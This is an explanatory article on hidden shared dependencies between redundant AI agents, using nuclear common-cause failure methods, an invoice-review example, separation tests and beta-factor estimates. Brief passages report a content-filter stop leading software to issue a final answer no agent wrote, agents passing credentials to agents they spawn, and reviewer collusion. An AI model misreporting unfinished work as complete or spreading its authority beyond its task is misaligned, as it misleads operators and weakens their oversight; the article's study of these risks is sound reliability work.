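# Hidden links between redundant AI components: shared credentials, tools and compute

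## Redundancy, independence and common-cause failure

Redundancy means running more components than a task needs, so that the work continues, or stays correct, when one of them fails. Aircraft carry several flight computers for this reason, and power stations keep spare pumps. Organisations that use AI have begun to do the same with agents. An agent is an AI model, now usually a large language model, that works towards a goal by calling tools, with some freedom to choose its steps. An operator might keep a second model ready in case the main one does not respond, or set one agent to check another's work. Components meant to cover for one another form a redundancy group.

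Redundant components protect the work only to the extent that they fail at different times. Two agents that log in with the same key both stop when the key expires, however reliable each one is. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail from one shared cause within the period when the operator needs them. The link may not show in ordinary use, since the two agents behave like separate systems until the key expires.

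### What an agent needs in order to run

A language model by itself only turns input, mostly text, into text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software around the model, which developers call scaffolding. Scaffolding carries out the actions the model writes down, returns the results to the model and connects it to outside tools. The model, scaffolding and tools all depend on resources that several agents can share.

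A credential is a key, token, password or certificate that a program uses to prove its identity and permissions. An agent that reads a customer database sends its credential with each request, and the database rejects the request if the credential has expired or an administrator has revoked it. Two agents can use the same credential, and issuing one is less work than issuing two.

A tool server gives agents access to a tool or a data source. The agent sends a request, say for all unpaid invoices from May, and the server runs the search and returns the result. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these exchanges. If a tool server stops, every agent that relies on it loses the tool. If it returns out-of-date records, the failure is worse in a way, because the agents carry on working.

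The model runs on specialised processors, often in a data centre owned by the company that sells access to it. A compute pool is the set of processors, serving software and usage quota that several components share. The quota caps how much a customer may send in a given time, so one busy agent can use it up and leave the others waiting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the general pattern as "shared resource management failure", in which agents each pursue a sensible goal but together degrade a finite resource.

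Isolation is a technically enforced barrier between components. Separate machines or a network rule that blocks traffic from one agent to another can provide it. An instruction telling an agent to leave another agent's files alone does not provide isolation, because the agent can still open the files if it misreads or loses track of the instruction.

### Forms of redundancy and what counts as failure

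Whether a redundancy group has failed depends on what it was meant to do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adopts the distinction between faults, errors and failures from earlier research on dependable computing. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a departure from the promised service. An agent can recover from an error without a failure. The promised service differs considerably between a fallback model, a pool of parallel workers, a set of voting replicas and an agent with a checker.

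A fallback model takes over when the main model gives no usable answer, and the group fails when no model in the chain gives one in time. Classmethod's *I investigated the fallback model settings (fallbackModel) in Claude Code*, a developer's blog post, compares two settings for Anthropic's Claude models that have nearly the same name but switch models for different reasons. The setting in Claude Code, a programming agent, switches when the first model is overloaded or unavailable. The setting in the API, the interface through which other programs call the models, switches when a safety classifier declines the request. Anthropic's documentation classes such a refusal as a normal response, not an error, so an operator who watches only the error count will miss it.

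The second setting is a poor defence against an outage. According to *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool Inspect, the retry takes place on Anthropic's own servers, within the same request. Anything that keeps the request from reaching those servers therefore blocks both the main model and the fallback. Anthropic says Claude Code also retries server errors, overloads and time-outs up to 10 times. This helps with a brief overload but not with a revoked key, because a retry adds no second component.

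Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists parallel workflows among the three patterns that come up most often in production, but parallel workers are not always redundant. Anthropic's engineering guidance distinguishes "sectioning", in which each worker does a different part of the job, from "voting", in which several runs attempt the same task. If ten workers each hold one section and one of them stops, its section is missing unless another worker can take it over. Interchangeable workers provide as much redundancy as they have spare capacity. If ten of them share work that needs at least eight, the group fails when a third worker stops.

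Voting replicas all answer the same question, and a rule or program called the voter combines their answers into one. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested such a group on a narrow task. Three models from different developers read saved web pages of the European Chemicals Agency and returned the hazard codes listed for a substance. The voter kept every code that a majority reported, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole set of codes matched the agency's record. The group fails when two replicas omit the same code. If they omit different codes, each code still has two votes and the voter keeps both.

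On substances with more than one hazard code, the strongest model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70, which was much better than the weakest model but no better than the strongest. In that run, a server error removed one replica. The fallback rule required the two remaining replicas to agree, and one of them had left out a code, so an availability problem led to a wrong answer. The study's reliability model did not include this rule. The test used nine hand-picked substances, so the failure rates are weak evidence about other tasks, but the same kind of failure could occur in any voting system that carries on with fewer replicas.

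A checker is a second agent that examines the first one's work before anyone acts on it. The pair fails when the worker is wrong and the checker passes the work. A checker that rejects sound work or does not answer causes a different kind of failure, and the operator has to decide in advance whether work may proceed without its approval. The problem, according to Wang and colleagues, is that checkers often share the worker's information. They cite an experiment in which researchers injected faults into tools. Agents reported the fault in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value.

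Access to better information is not enough either, because agents may not act on it. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the record already contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample includes only failures, so the figures don't measure how often checking works.

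### Independence

Two events A and B are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B)

that is, if the probability of both is the product of the separate probabilities. For two components this comes to saying that the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails.

Suppose that each of two agents fails on 1 occasion in 100 for reasons of its own. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of occasions, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that both agents use one key, and that the key fails on 1 occasion in 1,000 and stops both of them. They fail together if the key fails, or if the key works and each fails for its own reasons:

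0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

The chance that both agents are down is about 1 in 900, eleven times what it would be if they failed independently. The shared key fails only a tenth as often as either agent, yet it accounts for ten out of every eleven double failures. An operator who finds one agent down should expect to find the other down about 1 time in 10, compared with 1 in 100 if failures were independent.

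More reliable agents hardly reduce the joint failure rate. If each agent's own failure rate falls tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the joint rate only falls from about 1 in 909 to about 1 in 999. Adding a third agent on the same key, with the same failure rate as the original two, has the same effect. Harry Jones of NASA states the general rule for hardware that redundancy cannot bring the total failure probability below the probability of a common-cause failure. Jones (2025) also observes in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that most complete failures of highly redundant systems are common-cause failures for this reason. The failure probability of the voter in a group of replicas adds to the joint rate in the same way as the key's. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a voter that fails 5% of the time would remove most of the advantage their three-model vote had over the middle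 model alone.

AI components that share no key or server can still fail together, because their models resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, even though at least one of them had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%.

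Panels of AI judges, models that grade the output of other models, show the same loss. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that their ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges amounted to two effective votes. All of these studies measure wrong answers on test questions. They don't measure how often two models become unavailable together, which depends on where the models run and who pays for them.

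A short trial without double failures is weak evidence of independence. In the hazard-code experiment, the two weaker models would have failed together in about three runs if their failures had been independent, but they never did. However, the middle model's failures clustered on one of the seven substances and the weakest model's on three others, so the probability of no overlap by chance alone was 4/7.

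### Root cause and coupling factor

Much of the vocabulary for failures of this kind comes from nuclear engineering, especially from NUREG/CR-5485, a guide that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in 1998 for analysts estimating accident risk in power plants. Its main ideas were already present about ten years earlier in a Sandia National Laboratories paper, *A cause-coupling-defense approach to common cause failures*, which treated root causes, coupling and defences as connected concepts. A later NRC report still relies on the guide to define a group of components with a high potential for common-cause failure. Such components are usually similar in function, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

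According to the guide, a common-cause failure needs both a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic reason a component fails, which would have to be corrected to prevent a recurrence. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that cause. One of the guide's examples involves two relief valves, which should open when the pressure in a pipe or vessel reaches a set level. Technicians set both valves wrongly because they followed the same calibration procedure. The wrong setting explains why either valve fails, but the shared procedure is needed to explain why both do.

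An intervention can target either the root cause or the coupling. Correcting the procedure removes the root cause and so prevents both single and double failures. Giving the valves different procedures or different technicians removes the coupling, so a mistake in one procedure may still affect one valve but not the other. When two agents share a key, a reminder to renew it before it expires addresses the root cause, and a second key addresses the coupling. The second key also protects against causes that nobody anticipated, such as an administrator accidentally revoking the first.

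Curing the root causes of failure may reduce the number of failures that redundant components share, but it need not reduce the shared fraction of failures, which engineers call the beta factor. Jones puts the typical fraction at one tenth, which would mean that if a component fails 100 times over some period, 10 of those failures also affect its partner. If every cause of failure is halved, 50 failures remain, 5 of them shared, and the fraction is still one tenth. If the cures instead reach only causes that affect one component at a time, 50 failures remain, 10 of them shared, and the fraction has doubled. The fraction falls only when shared failures are removed proportionally faster than single ones, and the direct way to do that is to cut the coupling between components. Most of the defences Jones recommends are of this type, such as using components from different manufacturers, separating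 them physically, and avoiding a common control or power supply.

A single fraction also doesn't show which causes lie behind it. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) discusses a newer nuclear method that explicitly includes the causes in the estimate.

AI components have many possible coupling factors. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that agents built on different models still tend to share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data, so choosing different models removes only one coupling. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses an extreme case in which any three of five AI reviewers can approve an action. If three of them read the same stale monitoring data, that one fault is enough to push a bad decision through, whichever models they use. Adding reviewers does not help if the number of required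 approvals stays at three. These results come from proofs and simulations within a model of shared causes, and they do not show how often live reviewers would be misled.

### Cascades, shared equipment and unintended links

In a cascade, one component's failure makes the next one fail. In a hypothetical factory example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent, which had been working properly, relies on this forecast and places rush orders for materials. The agents after it plan on the same inflated number.

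One can tell a cascade from a common-cause failure by asking whether the second component would have failed even if the first had kept working. Suppose a main agent stops and all its work moves to a backup, which then exhausts its small quota. This is a cascade, because the backup would have kept running if the main agent had. A larger quota or a limit on the transferred work would prevent it. If the provider instead suspends the account under which both agents run, the failure is common-cause, because the backup would have stopped anyway. Only a separate account would have kept the backup running. A log could look much the same in both cases, with two failures a few seconds apart.

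A system's layout affects how far a cascade travels. Wang and colleagues cite a study with 29,000 runs in which researchers corrupted messages between agents. Flat arrangements, which left an alternative path for the evidence, still completed 53% of tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%.

Some failures are both cascading and common-cause failures. When an early agent passes the same wrong document to three voting replicas, the error cascades down the pipeline, and the document is a common cause of the replicas' errors. Adding more replicas at the end cannot correct the error, because they would receive the same document.

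Some dependencies are deliberate. A team may decide that all its agents should read one customer database, because two databases would become inconsistent, and accept that all the agents stop if it fails. Nuclear analysts model such shared equipment explicitly and usually reserve the term "common-cause failure" for dependencies not modeled this way. The wider definition used for AI components covers both kinds, because revoking a shared key stops both agents whether or not anyone had documented the link.

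Unintended dependencies are harder to deal with because no one accounts for them. He and Yu describe an action that two reviewers must both approve, each querying a different API. At the API level, misleading both reviewers takes two separate faults. But if the APIs draw on the same database, one fault in the database is enough. An operator whose diagram stops at the APIs will multiply the probabilities of the two faults as if they were independent.

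## Finding what redundant components share

To find out whether redundant components are separate, an operator can list what each one depends on and look for items that appear on more than one list. This catches many shared dependencies, but it misses those inside suppliers' systems and links that form only while the agents run. The operator therefore also has to break parts of the system on purpose and see what else stops working.

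### Naming the group and its protection

The inventory starts with a written statement of which components cover for one another and which failure they should prevent. Suppose a company has two agents, reviewer A and reviewer B, check its incoming invoices using models from different developers. Each reviewer compares the invoice with the supplier's bank details and agreed prices, and places a hold on the payment if something does not match. A payment program pays every invoice on its due date unless it finds a hold. The two reviewers form the redundancy group, and they are meant to ensure that the company pays a wrong invoice only if both miss it.

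The statement has to cover failures to respond as well as mistakes. A reviewer that is down can't hold an invoice, so if both are down until the due date, the company pays wrong invoices just as if both had misread them. If the program instead paid only after both reviewers approved, an outage would delay payments without releasing any wrong ones. But the second reviewer would then provide no redundancy for paying on time, because losing either reviewer would stop all payments. The effect of a shared key therefore also depends on the payment rule.

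### Tracing each member

The operator next traces each reviewer separately, preferably from the running configuration, because an architecture diagram shows the intended design, which may differ from what is running. The trace covers the reviewer's login identity, secrets, tools, data, compute, quota and network path, the pipeline that releases changes to it, and the staff who look after it.

Entries have to be exact enough to compare. "An API key" on both lists could mean one shared key or two separate ones, so each entry should include the key's identifier. Tracing dependencies one level further than seems necessary also helps, because two APIs may draw on one database, as in He and Yu's example.

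The table shows the result for the invoice company. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. The model gateway relays requests from the company's programs to outside model providers and limits how many the programs may send.

| Item traced | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | On both lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Invoice-review service account | Same account | Yes |
| Secrets | Account key; key for provider 1, stored in the gateway | Same account key; key for provider 2, stored in the gateway | Yes: account key and gateway |
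| Tools | Supplier-record server | Same server | Yes |
| Data | Supplier database behind that server | Same database | Yes |
| Compute | Provider 1's processors | Provider 2's processors | Not as far as the company knows |
| Quota | Quota with provider 1; gateway limit | Quota with provider 2; same gateway limit | Yes: gateway limit |
| Network | Model gateway | Same gateway | Yes |
| Release pipeline | Accounts team's pipeline | Audit team's pipeline | No |
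| Staff | Accounts team | Audit team | No |

Six of the nine rows contain a match, but the matches come from only three shared components: the service account, the supplier-record server with its database, and the gateway. The company tried to keep the reviewers independent by choosing two model developers and giving the agents to different teams. Even so, an expired account key or a gateway outage would stop both reviewers, and one wrong bank number in the supplier database would mislead both.

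The operator marks every item that appears twice, whether or not it looks dangerous, even if the reviewers have to share it. For example, both reviewers must read the same invoice and report to the same payment program, which acts as the voter. The payment program still belongs on the list because it can fail.

### Screening for similarities

Comparing identifiers finds the exact things that components share. Components can also fail together because they are similar, and NUREG/CR-5485, the 1998 nuclear guide, lists eight factors for analysts to look for. Most of them apply to AI components with little adaptation.

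| Factor in the guide | Counterpart among AI components |
|---|---|
| Same design | One model family, prompt template or scaffolding |
| Same hardware | One type of processor, driver or serving software |
| Same function | One job under one set of rules, so that the same unusual case tests every member |
| Same staff | One team or administrator who configures, updates and repairs them |
| Same procedures | One script or checklist for renewing keys, releasing prompts or testing |
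| Same interface | One tool server, gateway or message format |
| Same location | One machine, data centre, cloud region or customer account |
| Same environment | The same documents, peaks in demand and outside content, including anything an attacker plants |

The table is most useful for finding links that the trace misses. Suppose both teams at the invoice company had started from the same prompt template, which told the agent to ignore price differences below 2%. Because each team keeps its own copy, the trace would show no match, but both reviewers would let the same small overcharge through. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, lists a shared prompt as one way agents can lose their independence without colluding.

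Similarity between components justifies a closer look for a link but does not prove that one exists. According to the later NRC report, which discusses the need for revised guidance on grouping similar components, uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

The guide also requires engineers to look for coupling factors before giving credit for defences. The account key, for example, stays on the list with its automatic renewal noted beside it, because renewal removes only one root cause, expiry. An engineer who credited the renewal first might leave the key off.

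### What the inventory misses

A supplier's own dependencies rarely appear in its customers' records. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by a hand-built team of agents. In 26 of the runs, a model provider's content filter had stopped the agent directing the others, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labels published with the runs mostly blamed some other agent. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often filters stop agents in general, but it shows that such a stop can look like a finished job. If the software around both invoice reviewers reported "no discrepancy" whenever a filter cut them off, the company would see two completed reviews and pay.

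*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organisations to recognise the limits of what they can do on their own. In an inventory, this means writing "unknown" for anything the organisation cannot establish. For example, the invoice company's two model providers might rent processors in the same data centre, and the company could not tell this from its own configuration. It can ask both providers, but their answers will be out of date once either one moves its work elsewhere.

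Agents can also create links after the inventory is made. Reviewer A might leave a note in a shared folder that it has checked a supplier's bank details. If reviewer B reads the note and skips its own check, it now depends on A, although nobody connected the two. An agent that can start other agents might pass its credential to them. Yang and colleagues observe that the membership of such systems changes during a run, and that copied state or authority can outlast its source. Researchers have hardly tested this. Of the 44 evaluation works in the survey, 42 kept the membership fixed and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents.

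### Testing the separation

A separation test disturbs a resource that one component uses and checks whether the other component still does its job. At the invoice company, the reviewer's job is to catch errors, so the test needs planted invoices with known errors. Otherwise, a reviewer that answers every request but no longer notices errors would seem to be working.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. The company might begin with a copy of the system that cannot pay anyone, and test the live system only after the copy passes. It should disturb one thing at a time and run the same invoices undisturbed for comparison. It also has to confirm that each disturbance took effect. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, scheduled 16,200 faults in messages between agents, but 318 never reached their target because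 the run ended too early. They excluded those runs from the analysis. An operator who did not check would have counted any that succeeded as passes.

The simplest test is for the operator to revoke reviewer A's credential and check that A stops while B keeps placing holds. A program can often keep using a session it opened before the revocation, so the test only starts once A has lost access. At the invoice company, the reviewers share a credential, so revoking it stops both. If they had separate accounts, the test might pass. That would show that B can work without A's credential, but not that the reviewers log in independently, because one identity service might issue and check both credentials.

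The operator can test for a shared compute pool by throttling the pool that serves reviewer A and measuring reviewer B's response time and the share of invoices it finishes. If the reviewers use separate pools, both figures should stay within their normal range. The load on B has to be realistic, ideally matching the busiest hour of the month, because a shared pool with spare capacity behaves like two separate pools until demand rises. When the invoice company lowers the limit at its gateway, both reviewers slow down. Even if B had kept its pace, the two could still stop together in a full outage, which throttling does not imitate.

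Returning wrong data from one tool takes more preparation. The operator makes A's supplier-record lookup return a false bank number that matches the one on a planted invoice, and leaves B's lookup alone. A should approve the invoice and B should hold it. The false number should be plausible, since agents report plausible wrong values much less often than explicit errors. The invoice company would need a second server for this test, because one server currently answers both reviewers. If the company changed the record there, both would accept the false number and the company would pay the invoice. Even with two servers, passing the test would not rule out a shared database behind them, so the company would have to repeat the test with the false number in the database.

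The fault in an operator's test also has to last. If it is brief, an agent could recover by looking again, making components that share a dependency appear separate. On one group of website tasks, Zhou and colleagues removed a message that returned the result of a tool call, but agents could sometimes look at the page again. Of 110 runs in layouts with a single evidence path, 82 later received a new table from the page, and 74 of these succeeded. The other 28 runs received no new table, and all of them failed.

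The last of the four tests checks isolation. The operator puts a file containing a random string, but no instructions or secrets, in A's workspace and checks whether B can read it. Both B and a small program running with B's permissions should try, because the agent may decline or look in the wrong place. The test passes if the system denies access and the string appears nowhere in B's files, memory or output. The operator should repeat the test with A and B swapped, and also try to overwrite the file, because a system can grant write permission without read permission.

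If the invoice company controls workspace access by account, B can open A's file because both log in under the same account. If B were refused, that would rule out only the route the operator tried. B might still see what A wrote in a support ticket or left in a tool server's cache.

Agents vary from run to run, so a single pass is weak evidence when the outcome depends on the model. If reviewer B catches the planted invoice in 20 runs out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. About 300 runs without a miss would lower that limit to 1%. This assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real work, which is doubtful if every planted invoice contains the same kind of error. Testing a shared key takes far fewer runs, because revoking it has much the same effect every time. All of these results stop being valid when the configuration changes,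 so the operating procedures should include repeat tests.

### A large fault-injection experiment

Zhou and colleagues conducted the 29,000-run experiment that Wang and colleagues cite on the effect of a system's layout. It covered 100 tasks, ranging from online shopping to software repair, with three models and three layouts. A program intercepted messages between agents and dropped, delayed, shortened or altered them.

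In the sequential layout, a worker agent's evidence passes through a verifier to the agent that makes the decision. The flat layout keeps this route and adds a direct one from the worker to that agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor delegates the task and gets the worker's evidence back by a single route.

Much of the flat layout's lead, 53% of tasks completed against about 3% in the other two, came from where the faults occurred. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the handoff of finished evidence, where the flat layout has a second route. When the handoff message never arrived, the flat layout's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'. When the fault occurred before the routes divided, the second route gave almost no protection, and the difference was less than one point.

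Strict scoring may also have lowered the rates of about 3%. For some tasks, a run succeeded only if the expected evidence supported the result, so a correct answer could count as a failure.

Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing but the rest still looked valid. It was zero when the evidence handoff never arrived or missed its deadline, because the software detects a missing message more easily than an incomplete one. Operators therefore need to test with incomplete data as well as false data.

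The second route barely reduced these silent failures, which made up 17.6% of runs in the sequential layout and 16.6% in the flat one. It mostly removed failures that would have been noticed anyway, so about half of the remaining failures were silent. An operator who judged separation by the number of alarms would overestimate it.

Successful runs can also hide errors. In a smaller part of the study, the flat layout completed every run despite the faults, but an agent had accepted faulty evidence in 97.2% of them. A company that checked only whether it had paid the right invoices would not discover this until the second route failed too.

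Changing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of the failed runs, while changing to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. Zhou and colleagues replaced one model with another rather than having two models check each other, so they did not directly test the invoice company's design. Still, their results give little reason to expect that using models from two developers will make up for one bad supplier record.

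A series of small trials by Zhou and colleagues, with 18 runs in each condition, came closest to showing a common-cause failure. They added a protection that checked the evidence and fetched it again if something was wrong. With this protection, all 18 sequential runs recovered when the fault affected only the first handoff, but none recovered when it also affected the repeat delivery. The flat layout still completed all 18 runs in that case because it had another route. When the fault affected every route, the flat layout failed in all 18 runs, with or without the protection.

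Hierarchical layouts can also withstand faults better than flat ones. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested faulty agents instead of faulty messages, and the hierarchical layout lost about half as much accuracy as the flat layout and less than a quarter as much as the linear one. The paper's explanation is that an agent at the top saw several answers to the same sub-task. The supervisor in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues had only one worker's evidence. The two results are therefore compatible, and whether a layout is flat or hierarchical matters less than whether the deciding agent has another way to get sound information.

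Zhou and colleagues built all three layouts in one framework, AutoGen, and did not interfere with the agents' requests to model providers. Their results are therefore more relevant to the invoice company's supplier-record server than to its service account or gateway.

### Removing one link at a time

If a planted invoice gets past both reviewers, the company knows that the pair failed but not which link caused the failure. A log can show that both received the false bank number, but not that either would otherwise have caught the error. Yang and colleagues propose running the system with and without a particular relation between the agents to see whether the failure persists, changes in size or disappears.

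In the invoice company's case, the operator could give reviewer B supplier records from a separate source, leave the account and gateway unchanged, and put the false number back into A's records. If B now holds the invoice, the shared server explains the earlier miss. If B still passes it, there may be another link, or B may be bad at catching this kind of error. Running B alone with correct records would show which.

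Researchers often leave out such comparisons. Yang and colleagues identified 21 evaluation works that could have used a single agent as the control, and only 6 of them did. The other 15 show that an attack succeeds against a group of agents, but not that the group made it worse. For another 36 works, a single-agent version would have made no sense, and 12 of those varied the relation between the agents. The proposal has a limit, since some failures consist in the relation itself. Researchers can't study collusion between two reviewers by removing all contact between them, so the comparison has to keep the contact and vary something else.

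It is also hard to remove one shared dependency without changing anything else. A second supplier-record server may respond more slowly or arrange its records differently, and either difference could change what reviewer B does. Yang and colleagues advise changing only one dimension of the system where possible and reporting any others that change with it.

The comparison can also miss a link that contributes to a shared error. Suppose that both reviewers use the same server and that A also saves the false bank number in a folder that B reads. Separating the servers may change nothing, because B still gets the number from the folder. Closing the folder may change nothing either, because the server still supplies the number. The operator sees the effect only after removing both links. The invoice company's inventory has three links, so the operator can test all eight combinations. Ten links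 would give 1,024 combinations, and the operator would have to choose which ones to test.

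## Estimating how much redundancy is left

Neither an inventory nor a separation test measures how often a whole redundancy group fails. At the invoice company, this is the joint miss rate, the fraction of wrong invoices that both reviewers let through. Suppose each reviewer misses 2% of wrong invoices. If the misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000 wrong invoices. The remaining task is to estimate how far the true rate is above this.

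### The beta factor

Let p be the probability that one reviewer misses a wrong invoice, and let β, the beta factor, be the fraction of those misses whose cause also affects the other reviewer. The standard model, described in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, assumes that a shared cause defeats every member of the group. Each reviewer's misses then fall into two parts. Shared causes make both reviewers miss with probability βp. The other misses have probability (1 − β)p and arise separately in each reviewer, so they coincide with probability ((1 − β)p)². The joint miss rate Q is roughly the sum:

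Q ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The sum counts some rare overlaps twice, which makes no practical difference when p is small.

Jones gives 0.1 as a typical value of β for hardware. With that value and p = 0.02, the first term is 0.002 and the second is 0.018², or about 0.0003. Q is therefore about 0.0023, almost six times the rate for independent failures, and shared causes account for 86% of it.

Adding a third reviewer with the same p and β changes the squared term to a cube but doesn't change the first term, so Q only falls to about 0.0020. Halving β with two reviewers lowers Q to about 0.0014, so at these values the company gains more from halving the coupling than from adding a reviewer.

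In this estimate, a third reviewer adds little, partly because the model assumes that a shared cause defeats every reviewer. Plant records show that shared causes sometimes spare some components, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its procedures describe the model as only slightly pessimistic for groups of up to three or four components and more pessimistic for larger groups. If half the causes that defeat any two reviewers spared the third, adding the third would lower Q to roughly 0.0010.

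These calculations assume that a single hold stops a payment. If the company had three reviewers and required two holds, a wrong invoice would go through whenever any two reviewers missed it. With β = 0.1, that would happen at a rate of about 0.0030, which is higher than the rate for two reviewers who can each stop a payment alone.

### Adding a known shared fault

Suppose the company learns that its supplier-record server misleads both reviewers on 0.3% of wrong invoices. This gets its own term. Either the server misleads both reviewers, or it works and they miss the error for other reasons:

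0.003 + 0.997 × 0.0023 ≈ 0.0053

The table compares this with the earlier results. The last row assumes two servers, each of which misleads its own reviewer on 0.3% of wrong invoices, independently of the other.

| Arrangement | Wrong invoices that every reviewer misses, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Two independent reviewers | 4 |
| Two reviewers, β = 0.1 | 23 |
| Three reviewers, β = 0.1 | 20 |
| Two reviewers, β = 0.05 | 14 |
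| Two reviewers, β = 0.1, one shared server | 53 |
| Three reviewers, β = 0.1, one shared server | 50 |
| Two reviewers, β = 0.1, separate servers | 24 |

Giving the server its own term follows the nuclear industry's practice of modelling known shared equipment explicitly. β then covers only the causes the model does not list. For the invoice reviewers, these would include similar training data and the links inside suppliers' systems that are marked as unknown in the inventory.

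The company could instead include the server's errors in β. Each reviewer's total miss rate would then be about 0.023, of which 0.005 is shared, so β would be about 0.22. For the present system, this gives the same Q of 0.0053. But if better prompts halved the reviewers' own misses, the total miss rate would fall to about 0.013, and the old β would give a joint miss rate of 0.0029. The true rate would be about 0.0041, because better prompts don't fix the server, which would still mislead both reviewers on 0.3% of wrong invoices.

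A separate term also lets the company estimate the benefit of a second server, which here would reduce joint misses from 53 to 24 per 10,000. If the company measured the 2% miss rate while both reviewers were using the server, that rate already includes the server's errors, and the company should subtract them before applying β to avoid counting them twice.

### Testing the model on a real vote

Tunctürk and colleagues used a similar split for their vote on chemical hazard codes. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B each read the pages for nine substances ten times, which made 270 calls, three of which failed with server errors. The probability that the voted system fails is

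v + (1 − v)Φ

where v is the probability that the voter itself fails and Φ is the probability that at least two models do. To calculate Φ, they assume that a fraction γ of the strongest model's failures has a shared cause that defeats all three, and that the remaining failures are independent.

The main estimate sets v to 0.001 and γ to zero, and assumes that 80% of requests would concern substances with several hazard codes. The results are ranges because they depend on assumptions made before seeing the data. The vote's estimated failure rate is 3.6% to 6.2%, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the strongest model alone, 8.2% to 12.6% for the middle one and 33.9% to 37.7% for the weakest. Estimating the vote's failure rate from the voted answers themselves gives 1.2% to 5.0%, which overlaps the strongest model's range. The vote was clearly better than the two weaker models but did not clearly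 beat the strongest.

The vote masked 36 of the 37 failures by single models, but the strongest model made none of those errors, so an operator who used it alone would have avoided all 37. The one unmasked failure occurred in the run that had already lost a replica to a server error (HTTP 503).

Raising γ from zero to one moves the top of the vote's range only from 6.2% to 7.2%. Raising v to 0.05 moves the whole range to between 8.3% and 10.8%. Shared causes may matter more than the small effect of γ suggests, because γ applies only to the strongest model's failures, and that model had almost none. The calculation also leaves out any cause that misleads only the two weaker models, although two wrong models are enough to lose a vote.

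Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They supplied the values of γ and v rather than estimating them. The codes are public, so the models may have memorized some of them in training. The predicted and measured ranges come from the same runs, so their overlap shows consistency rather than a successful prediction. Repeated readings of one page are not independent, so the 267 usable calls might be worth as few as nine independent ones. Counting each substance once widens the vote's predicted range to between 4.8% and 40.7%, and the data then can't distinguish the vote from the best model.

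### A reliability claim that assumes independence

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for a system that breaks a task into small actions, gives each action to several agents and takes a vote. According to the paper, when each agent has a 5% error rate and the vote can grow to 13 agents, the system makes 3.4 errors per million actions.

The proof assumes that the agents' errors are independent because each run uses a different random seed and sampling temperature. These settings affect which words a model chooses, but they do not change what it learned or the prompt it receives. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, found that the same model with the same prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the seed.

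The figure of 3.4 errors per million does not appear to be a count of observed errors. The paper's appendix derives its error rates from the binomial formula for independent trials, and the paper never gives the number of actions tested. Observing a rate that low would take about 880,000 actions without an error. For 13 independent agents with a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 1 error per million, not 3.4.

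Patel and colleagues consider correlated errors, but their formula undermines the result. They treat the agents as sharing a single outcome in a fraction ρ of cases, where ρ is the error correlation, and as independent in the rest. The error rate then cannot fall below ρp, however many agents vote. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between model families, so the floor is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. That correlation is optimistic for 13 votes, because the evaluation used only three models. Some would have to vote several times, and the reported correlation between repeated runs of one model is 0.18 at best.

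Eleven agents miss the target even without any correlation, as the paper's list of required group sizes implies. Its claim that 11 agents could meet the target with a correlation of up to 0.99 is therefore wrong. With 13 agents, the formula allows a correlation of about 0.00005.

The design is still useful. At a correlation of 0.08, five agents would cut a 5% error rate to about 0.5%. The paper also concedes that voting can't correct a bias that every agent shares.

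### The same doubt about human programmers

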